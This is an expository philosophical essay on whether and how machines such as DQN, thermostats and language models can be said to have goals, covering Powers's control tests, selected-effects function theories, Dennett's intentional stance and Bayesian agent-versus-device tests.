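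The natural repair is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. It would pounce. But it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and we wouldn't say that it was crouching there for cream. Tugby adds a case in which the test fails in the opposite direction. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one all along. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing interfered doesn't solve the problem, because a list of possible interferences would never end, and defining "interference" as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the claim trivially true.

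Some philosophers conclude that the goal must be represented inside the system, so that the cat is waiting for a mouse because it has a mouse in mind. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have such representations. The cruise control suggests that very little may be needed. It stores the number 65, which a mechanic could read even if the hill was so steep that the car never got near that speed. The number is a target only because the controller compares the car's speed with it. Scheffler's cases show that what a system is doing at a given moment may fit several goals equally well, though they don't prove that every goal needs something as rich as a thought about mice. To choose between the goals, an observer has to look inside the system or run more tests.

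### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, gave such tests a definite procedure. He held that control systems control what they sense, and that a person's purpose is an internal setting, the *reference signal*, with which the person keeps some perception in line. Nobody can observe the setting directly, but an experimenter can find out which variable it governs:

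1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that variable, and work out how much it would move if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance.
3. Compare this with how much it actually moves. If it moves far less, the system may be controlling it. If not, make another guess.
4. Check that the system senses the variable, for instance by blocking its view.

In one experiment, Powers showed people four bars of light on a screen, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two of them in one direction and two in the other. Each person chose one bar and held it still, and the experimenter had to work out which one.

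Suppose the handle and the disturbance would each give a bar's position a variance (a measure of spread around the average) of 100. If the two were unrelated, the expected variance would be their sum, 200. If the observed variance is only 2, something is holding the bar in place. Powers's *stability factor* is 1 minus the square root of expected over observed variance, which here is 1 − √(200/2), or −9. Controlled bars typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others scored close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the others made no difference.

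Ordinary correlations would have misled the experimenter. The handle's position typically correlated with the disturbance, which the person could not see, at a magnitude above 0.99, and with the bar the person was watching and controlling at a magnitude below 0.1. Good control removes nearly all the variation that a stimulus-response analysis relies on.

The test can also detect goals less obvious than keeping a bar still. When Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant, some kept two bars level with each other while both moved up and down. The difference between the bars' heights passes the test, though neither height would by itself. There were at least 16 such quantities to choose from, and a person with one handle could control only one at a time.

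Once the experimenter has found the variable, they can use it to predict new behaviour. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every ten lever presses and keeps its supply at two pellets a minute by pressing 20 times a minute. If each pellet now takes 20 presses, a rat that controlled its supply perfectly would press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter instead gives it two free pellets a minute, it should stop pressing. Powers cites experiments in which animals did stop when free food matched their usual rate.

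The check on sensing also rules out the marble, because the bowl reduces its movement without any sensor that could be covered. A thermostat passes the whole test, and the test can show which variable it controls. If someone warms the sensor by hand, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, so the thermostat controls the temperature at the sensor, not the room's.

The procedure is less useful when a goal isn't a quantity to keep steady. A chess player trying to checkmate an opponent doesn't hold any obvious feature of the board constant, and a snake's strike is over before anyone could disturb it and watch for a correction. Weak control is also hard to detect. An engine set to hold 65 on a hill too steep for it may barely reduce the effect of the disturbance, and so look like an engine with no target.

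The experimenter can guess the wrong variable. If two variables always move together, both will pass the test, and only a disturbance that separates them can show which one the system controls. The experimenter must also think of the right variable, which was hard even with four bars on a screen. Scheffler's cat is still a problem too. An experimenter can release a mouse and then put down a bowl of cream, and learn that the cat will chase the mouse and drink the cream, but not which of them it was waiting for.

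## Can a history of selection give a machine its goals?

We can try to find out what Scheffler's crouching cat is waiting for by asking where the habit came from. Cats crouch at holes because earlier cats that did so got mice, not cream, and left more kittens. If this history can determine the cat's purpose, it might also determine a trained neural network's, since training keeps the settings that work and changes the ones that don't.

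### Three accounts of function

A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by proposing that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump. But this definition also counts effects that aren't functions. *Functional explanation* describes a pebble that props up a rock in a stream. Without the rock, the current would wash the pebble away, so the pebble is there because it props up the rock, yet that isn't its function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats another counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it.

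Requiring a history of copying excludes both. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) holds that a thing has a *proper function* if, roughly, it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists because they did it. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends a similar account for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect that natural selection selected it for. Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993) regards much of the work since 1973 as refining Wright's idea, but Millikan denies that her account overlaps with Wright's, since his "because" doesn't refer to past causes. The historical version is usually called the *selected-effects* account.

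The main advantage of defining function by history is that it explains how a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. A can opener of a completely new design is still a can opener even if it has never opened a can, because a product can also derive its function from whatever produced it. Millikan objects that definitions based on what a thing can do now have no good way to include broken things.

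Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that a heart's function could explain its presence. An artificial pump would circulate the blood too, so circulation doesn't explain why there is a heart and not a pump. He argued that the heart's function helps explain what the circulatory system can do, just as each worker's task helps explain how an assembly line makes its product. On this *causal-role* account, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the whole that someone is explaining. One could explain the circulatory system's noise by citing the heart's thump, but Cummins sees little point in this because it only breaks a noise down into other noises.

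The *organisational* account defines a part's function as its contribution to maintaining the system that maintains it. The heart supplies blood to the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. This account doesn't depend on ancestry, but it has trouble explaining the function of sex organs in certain salmon, which die from using them. Cummins used the same example against a similar proposal. A related account, which *Rethinking Functions* contrasts with the selected-effects account, defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. It assumes that organisms have goals, so it can't explain where those goals come from.

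### The accounts applied to one network

DQN, a system from 2015, learnt to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Suppose its engineers train it on one game and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine which move it makes in response to a screen.

On the organisational account, the frozen network has no functions, because nothing it does helps preserve its weights. The file that stores them would last just as long if the network lost every game. Revenue from a commercial model may pay for its servers, but then the company is the system that maintains itself, and the model is at most one of its parts.

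The causal-role account does give functions to the network's parts. If some units track an enemy's position and others use it to estimate how dangerous a move is, each has a function relative to the network's ability to play well. But the account doesn't give the whole network a goal, because the analyst chooses which ability to explain. Someone explaining why the network always loses on a certain level could cite the same units for their contribution to losing.

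Only the selected-effects account seems to give the network something it is supposed to achieve. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* (2024) applies this account to language models, treating training as a form of artificial selection. On this view, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces.

### What training selects

It isn't obvious that training involves selection. In a standard formula that Buller discusses, a trait has a function only if there was selection for it "over alternative items". Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. If a weight is 2.0, the loss rises at a rate of 3 per unit of weight, and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 1.7. Gradient descent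 calculates this change directly, without creating many alternative networks and keeping the best.

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson drops the requirement that a trait must help its bearer reproduce. He requires only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, but it's hard to say what that population would be in a single network. Butlin instead follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in treating learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. This seems better, since the weights have their present values because of what earlier values did, whether or not anything competed with them.

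There remains the matter of what the weights are for. DQN doesn't adjust them directly to raise its score. For each screen and move, it estimates the total score still to come, giving less weight to later points. After each move it corrects the estimate by the *temporal difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the old estimate for making move *a* on screen *s*, R is the number of points just earned, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move on the next screen. The discount factor γ, say 0.9, reduces the value of later points.

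Suppose a player can take a coin, which earns one point and ends the round, or fetch a key, which earns nothing but lets the player open a door worth ten points. All estimates start at zero, and for simplicity each one moves by the full error. In the first round in which the player fetches the key and opens the door, the error for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the error for opening the door is 10. The next time, the error for fetching the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate is now nine for the key and one for the coin, so the player chooses the key.

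Strictly speaking, then, training keeps weights that estimate future score accurately, and the system scores highly by acting on those estimates. The weights could be described as being for estimating, for choosing the key or for earning points. The same problem arises in biology. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things and survived because many of those things were flies, so natural selection could be said to have favoured snapping at flies or snapping at small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports doubts about whether behaviour and evolutionary history can ever determine exactly what a state represents.

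Training also keeps by-products. The network may jiggle the joystick whenever nothing is near, because doing so never lowered its score. Like the heart's thump, the jiggle has no function on the selected-effects account, but anyone predicting the network's moves would have to include it.

### From functions to goals

Even if everyone agreed on the network's function, the network might not have a goal. A heart can perform its function well or badly, but it doesn't seek anything. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* makes the general point that the products of an optimisation process may have goals of their own but need not.

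Butlin tries to close this gap by looking at the kind of learning involved. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learnt to respond to one of its internal states because that state correlates with something outside the system. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, a 2012 network that learnt to label photographs, also meets it. Since AlexNet doesn't pursue any goals, Butlin takes this as a reason to require more.

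AlexNet learnt by *supervised learning*. After each photograph it received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN never learns what the right move was, and its moves change what it sees next. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent, and as having goals, only if:

- it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning;
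- information about how outputs affect later inputs influences this process, which functions to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

Freezing DQN's weights makes no difference, because its moves still come from the process that trained it, though some researchers would count a frozen policy as an agent only together with that process. Butlin denies agency to a planner whose programmer supplied its model of the environment, because the planner learns nothing. A hand-written chess engine that searches twenty moves ahead would therefore have no goal, which is hard to accept if we talk about goals to predict what a system will do.

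In 2022 Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. A language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning on whole software tasks seems to meet both conditions. The file it opens determines what it reads next, and its reward depends on whether the finished program works.

The same contrast appears in the debate about whether a language model's words mean anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a history of selection or learning can give internal states a standard of correctness, and that models fine-tuned on human feedback are especially likely to qualify. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) replies that such theories became credible by explaining animals selected for feeding and fleeing, and that they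 explain little about systems selected for adequate language. This objection also matters for goals. If raters reward a model for text they like, its history supports the goal "produce text that raters like" better than any aim the text describes. The objection is weaker for an agent whose reward depends on whether its program works.

The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* warns against relying on the terminology of reinforcement learning. Researchers already called policies "agents" in 1995, before deep learning, and the post treats reinforcement learning's success in games and robotics as only weak evidence that it produces agent-like thinking. Butlin's definition doesn't require agent-like thinking, so meeting it shows less than it may seem to. Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from the goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit.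 DQN relies on stored estimates and never looks ahead, so its behaviour is much closer to habit.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something closer to acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the present ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. By that definition, there is a good case that the chess engine is an agent, but it is doubtful that DQN is, whatever their histories.

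### Swampman and the mimic

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* would walk, talk and greet Davidson's friends just as Davidson did. Its heart has the function of pumping blood on the causal-role and organisational accounts, but no function on the selected-effects account. If goals require a history of learning, Swampman isn't trying to get a drink when it reaches for a glass of water.

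Millikan accepts this result for a similar case, comparing the accidental double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but has the wrong underlying nature. The theory is meant to describe what underlies purposes in the actual world, where nothing so complex has ever come about by accident. Millikan adds that nothing in the double could be defective, because its parts have no standard to fall short of. Butlin also thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

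An ordinary copy of a trained network isn't a Swampman, because it inherits the original's history along with its weights. Engineers could build something closer to a Swampman by recording the move DQN makes on every screen and using supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin holds that this mimic is not an agent even if it matches DQN move for move, because its own learning never responded to the results of the moves. On Millikan's theory, the mimic could still have the function of playing the game, derived from the engineers if they built it for that purpose.

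### Malfunction and new conditions

Suppose a memory fault alters some of DQN's weights, and DQN starts walking past the key. Judged only by its present behaviour, DQN could be pursuing some other goal perfectly, like the twitching robot. The selected-effects account rules this out because the old weights were there for helping to earn points, and by that standard the altered ones malfunction.

Now suppose the weights are intact, but a designer moves the key and DQN walks to where the key used to be. Millikan points out that a mouse normally flees a cat but won't do so under water, which doesn't make the mouse defective. Normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which its ancestors' behaviour helped them survive. For DQN they are the levels it trained on, so DQN has failed to earn the points, but it isn't broken.

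Nor could anyone have predicted the failure from DQN's history. If the key was always in the top left corner during training, a network that headed for the key and one that headed for the corner would have earned the same points, so training would not have favored either. The two networks would have the same selected function but would behave differently once the key moved. Conversely, an exact mimic of DQN would have a different history but would still go to the same empty corner.

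## Does having a goal depend on who describes the system?

We can't determine from DQN's training history whether it learnt to head for the key or for the corner, but we can find out by watching it play a few games with the key in new places. According to an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed from 1971 onwards, a system has whichever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, wherever they came from. On this approach, the corner is DQN's goal if "it is going to the corner" predicts its moves better than "it is going to the key".

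Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer:

- From the *physical stance*, we start from the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature. With a computer this is hopeless in practice, but it is the only way to predict a breakdown, such as what flood water will do to the circuits.
- From the *design stance*, we assume that the machine works as designed and follow its program step by step. People do something similar when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
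- From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer will make the best move it can, given its goals and its information.

The three stances are compatible. One person can take the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while rewriting its program and the physical stance while repairing it. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict by following the code, so an opponent had to predict their moves by asking what a good player would do.

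In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a procedure for predicting what a system will do. We decide to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know without running any maze experiments that it will go toward the cheese.

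In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can predict a computer's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and set aside whether it really has them. In 1981 he made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to having them.

### Why prediction might be enough

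Dennett (1991) defends this in *Real Patterns* using pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, but a computer has added random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the errors is shorter, as long as there are not too many errors. With the most efficient code, the list of errors takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900, and the bars have disappeared.

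Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. Giving each picture a name, such as "F", doesn't count as a short description, because a scheme that could name every possible picture would need names 900 bits long, as long as the full list. The utility function constructed to fit the twitching robot doesn't count as a short description for the same reason.

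The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Someone could build a working computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer could predict everything it did from the rule for single cells, but would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could instead assume that White's goal was to win and look for its best move. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine, but it would take far less work.

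The argument then runs as follows:

1. Treating some systems as rational predicts what they do, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a physical prediction.
2. This can work only if their behaviour contains a pattern, because nobody can compress random data.
3. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it.
4. Having a goal consists in showing such a pattern, so a system has the goals that appear in its most predictive interpretation.

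The first three steps are hard to deny. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs but, as Dennett remarks, nobody has become rich by betting on them. Critics object to the fourth step, since one could accept that the pattern is real and still deny that exhibiting it is all there is to having a goal. Compression is also a weak test. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, recalls criticising a similar proposal because it gave no coherent way to tell which of the many patterns in a dataset are evidence of something in the world.

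### Lecterns, Martians and hidden machinery

Dennett raised one objection in a lecture. The lectern in the room could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. If correct prediction is enough for a system to have goals, then everything has goals.

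Dennett replies that treating the lectern as having beliefs and desires gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. This reply rules out lecterns but not thermostats, and Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. These beliefs are hardly about heat, though, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would come to be about this room and this boiler. Dennett sees no point in this series of additions at which real beliefs begin.

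The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians are clever enough to predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would not need the intentional stance, so our goals might seem to exist only for observers as limited as we are.

Dennett answers that the Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still miss something. They would not understand what had happened unless they also saw that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman hears on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating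 every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

For Dennett, an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it successfully predicts the system's behavior. This answers the objection that goals exist only in the observer's mind. It doesn't show that goals add anything to a complete physical prediction, and Dennett doesn't claim they do.

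Others object that the stance ignores how a system produces its behaviour. A player that looks up every move in a huge table could be as predictable as one that plans, and the philosopher Ned Block based a well-known argument on this possibility. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, among structures in the brain.

Dennett replies by describing a second program that makes the striped picture. The first program printed perfect bars and then added errors. The second scatters black dots most thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picks a small window at random and gives every dot in it the majority colour. Sharp bars gradually appear, although none were stored in the program. In the same way, orderly behaviour doesn't have to come from an orderly list of beliefs inside the system.

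Dennett thinks there are limits on what could be inside a system that has beliefs. Each small increase in what a system can sense or do tends to multiply the complexity its designer has to handle, so anything as versatile as a person must have some compact way of representing the world. He thinks some version of Fodor's theory will probably prove correct, but that this would be a discovery about brains, not part of what "belief" means.

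### When two interpretations work equally well

Suppose Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs and desires to Ella. Each makes 100 predictions about her and gets 90 right, but they make different mistakes. Brown misjudges what she will order in restaurants, while Jones fails to foresee one momentous decision. Both treat their own mistakes as noise. Dennett holds that both may have found real patterns, and that there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs and desires is really Ella's.

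Donald Davidson, whose Swampman appeared above, agreed that we find beliefs and desires by interpreting what people say and do, but he thought rival interpretations were harmless. He compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett considers this a poor comparison because Brown and Jones make different bets about what Ella will do, while the choice of temperature scale never affects a prediction about whether water will freeze.

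David Lewis expected there to be only one best interpretation of what a person believes, desires and means. In a 1974 article, he asked which interpretation best fits all the physical facts about the person, given constraints such as rationality. If the known constraints ever allowed two perfect solutions, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. Anyone trying to determine an AI system's goals needs Lewis to be right, or at least needs the remaining interpretations to agree about the dangerous cases.

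### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, turn interpretation into a mathematical test. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the system can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from signals. Biehl and Virgo take a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. To interpret it, an observer proposes a POMDP and assigns to each internal state a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state of the world. The interpretation is consistent if:

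- whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives after that input;
- in every internal state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. They ask only whether the intentional stance fits without contradiction, whereas Dennett asked whether it predicts better than the alternatives.

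For example, suppose a toy mouse has two internal states, L and R. A smell from the left puts it in L, and a smell from the right puts it in R. It steps left in L and right in R. For the POMDP, suppose a coin toss before each step decides which side the cheese is on, and the smell comes from that side nine times in ten. A step towards the cheese earns one point.

Suppose L means "90% sure that the cheese is on the left" and R means "90% sure that the cheese is on the right." After a smell from the left, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9 that the cheese is on the left. The mouse's earlier belief doesn't affect this result, because the cheese's position is drawn afresh each time. Stepping left then earns 0.9 points on average, and stepping right earns 0.1. Both conditions hold, so the mouse counts as an agent looking for cheese.

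The mouse also counts as an agent avoiding cheese. Suppose instead that the smell comes from the wrong side nine times in ten, and that the mouse earns a point for stepping away from the cheese. State L now means "90% sure that the cheese is on the right", and stepping left is still best. The mouse takes the same steps under both interpretations, so we cannot tell them apart by watching it.

Checking the mouse's nose would not help either, because Biehl and Virgo require only that beliefs be consistent, not that they be correct. Dennett's procedure does better because it attributes the beliefs a system ought to have in its actual situation. If the smell usually comes from the correct side, we should therefore prefer to describe the mouse as a cheese-seeker.

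The conditions do rule out some interpretations. A mouse that alternated between L and R whatever it smelt could not be interpreted as looking for cheese in the first POMDP, since it would sometimes become 90% sure of the left just after a smell from the right. But it would fit another POMDP, in which the cheese alternates sides and the smell carries no information. Biehl and Virgo prove that some machines have consistent interpretations, and that the beliefs in those interpretations change as the standard solution of a POMDP requires. They don't prove that a machine has only one consistent interpretation, and the toy mouse shows that it may have more than one.

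### Everything has an interpretation

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They assume that an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and ask which tasks that behaviour would be optimal for. A task consists of an environment, which may be nothing like the real one, and a success signal that the system never sees. The behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

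Every system is optimal for at least one task, because all behaviour is equally good when success is impossible. A stricter test requires a task for which *only* the system's actual behaviour is optimal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that exactly the deterministic systems pass this test. A deterministic system passes because a task can be tailored to it, like the twitching robot's utility function, so that any departure from its actual behaviour means failure. Random behaviour fails the test because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so are they.

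A robot that twitches according to a fixed list therefore passes, while one that twitches at random does not. This distinction does not separate agents from other things, and McGregor and colleagues present it as a challenge to tests that try to identify agents from behaviour, such as the Bayesian test in *Agents and Devices*. Such tests can still work if they favour simpler goals.

Random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a system with limited abilities, such as limited memory. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, he leaves at the first, and if he never turns, he misses both. Turning with probability one half at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, and every other policy without memory does worse.

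The beliefs we attribute to a system, even at a single moment, can depend on how we describe its goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X, and otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, so the system should choose B. This behaviour fits a system that is sure it is in Y, but it also fits one that thinks Y is only 10% likely and doesn't care about a second success.

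McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't determine which interpretation is better or more natural. Dennett's theory depends on that comparison, which is supposed to rule out unjustified attributions of goals, so their formalisation leaves out an essential part of his theory.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency makes sense until the observer has made four choices, which they call a reference frame:

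- *Boundary*: what belongs to the system. When a person pokes at something with a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings.
- *Source of action*: which variables to use in deciding whether the system causes its own behaviour. A wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, whereas a bird flaps its own wings.
- *Goal*: which goals are meaningful. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have 20 degrees as its goal.
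- *Adaptation*: which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. They show convincingly that such choices are necessary, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they also claim. Two people who draw the boundary of a robot differently are talking about different systems and need not disagree. The troublesome choice is which goals are meaningful, because two people can consider the same system, with the same boundary and variables, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it has a goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might determine which frame to use, which would bring back Dennett's criterion. Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measures of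 goal-directedness altogether.

### What does a chatbot want?

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the view that a language model is like a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but creates no content. One problem for this view is that a model can use a new name to refer to a new thing, so the name can't have inherited its meaning from earlier writers. The model's ability to refer this way can be explained if it has beliefs, desires and intentions. *Interpretationism*, a family of views that includes Dennett's and Davidson's, allows for this because it holds that a system has such attitudes if and only if they explain its behaviour well. The paper stresses that having them requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that very simple creatures might qualify.

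For an interpretationist, what a chatbot wants depends on which desires best explain its replies. If we suppose that it wants to help the user, we can predict that it will answer the question, fix the bug and ask what an unclear request means. We can predict much less by supposing that it wants to produce likely text, because almost any reply would be likely in some text or other.

A character in the forum dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* rejects this way of reasoning. When another character shows a conversation in which GPT-4 acts as a cooperative assistant, the sceptic replies that this is just role play, and adds that the same model would claim to be a cat or a rock if given a different system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation). On this view, the assistant's goals belong to a role, and the model doesn't have them, just as an actor playing Macbeth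 doesn't want the Scottish throne.

But we know the actor doesn't want the throne because of what he does after the play. "He wants to give a good performance" explains his behaviour on and off the stage, so it is the better interpretation. With a language model, we can look for behaviour that stays the same when the role changes. If the model refuses to help build a weapon whether it is playing an assistant, a cat or a pirate, then avoiding that harm is a better candidate for the model's own goal than anything the cat character wants. If no behaviour stays the same, an interpretationist can still attribute the goal to the model together with its prompt, which is a choice of boundary in Abel and colleagues' sense.

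Some philosophers ask for more than a good explanation of behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* looks for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks whether chatbots answer us for reasons, as people do when they want something and believe that speaking will get it. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) think it implausible that models have the intentions that literal meaning requires. If they are right, a chatbot's "I want to help" has no literal meaning, so it isn't a report of what the chatbot wants.

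The role-play view is less reassuring when the model can use tools. If a user tells a language-model agent to play a ruthless trader and gives it a brokerage account, "it wants to make as much money as possible" may predict its trades very well, and those trades involve real money even if the goal belongs only to the character.

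## Can behaviour alone tell an agent from a device?

*Agents and Devices* turns Dennett's criterion into a calculation for an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The observer scores how well two kinds of description predict the outputs. A device description gives only an input-output rule, while an agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever best serves that goal, apart from occasional errors. From the two scores, the observer calculates the probability that the system is an agent.

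A system can count as an agent by this test without planning. AlphaGo's policy network picks moves directly from the board position, and it plays at a high level even without the search through future moves that normally accompanies it. The description "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a description of the network as a device, which would have to list a huge number of seemingly arbitrary weights.

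### Inferring goals from movements

The agent side of the calculation builds on *inverse planning*, which infers a goal by running a model of planning backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another in this way. Their model works out how someone with each possible goal would probably act, and then applies Bayes' rule:

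P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model assumes that people usually take efficient routes to their goals but sometimes make mistakes.

In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes containing three possible goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. If the dot went round the wall, people thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. A model in which the dot had one fixed goal could explain such a path only as a series of mistakes, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. A model that allowed the goal to change reached 0.97. When people judged afterwards what the goal had been at an earlier point, the correlations were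 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

A much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96 and 0.91. Most of the paths therefore gave little reason to prefer inverse planning. The best evidence for it came from paths whose latest moves fitted two goals equally well, because people still took the earlier moves into account.

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so nobody had to consider whether a dot had a goal at all. They mentioned that question as a possible extension, and *Agents and Devices* addresses it by adding devices as an alternative to agents.

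### The two mixtures

Suppose the observer has recorded a system's inputs x and actions y over T steps. Many different devices might have produced those actions, so the observer takes a weighted average over them, called a *mixture*:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would act this way given those inputs, and w_d is the weight the observer gave that device beforehand. The agent mixture averages over utility functions instead:

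M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

The term π_u(y | x) is the probability that a system pursuing utility function u would act this way. At each step, such a system takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, and choosing the value that fits best after the fact would be cheating, as it was with the 0.8 fitted to the mouse's ten rounds. The calculation instead averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely beforehand. With two possible actions, one of which is always better, the average for n optimal actions out of T is:

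1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, n)]

C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n steps out of T. For eight moves to the right out of ten, the formula gives 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495, a log-likelihood of −6.2. That is better than the coin toss's −6.9 but worse than the −5.0 of the hypothesis fitted afterwards. With more than two actions, the formula also divides by the number of best actions at each step where the system took one, and by the number of other actions at each step where it didn't.

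If the observer starts by thinking agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

For weighting the devices in the mixture, *Agents and Devices* in principle favours a *simplicity prior*, which gives a device whose description takes ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. A 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit description about one in a million. If one device in the mixture predicts the system perfectly, the mixture's total score falls short of perfect by at most the length of that device's description in bits, however long the observer watches.

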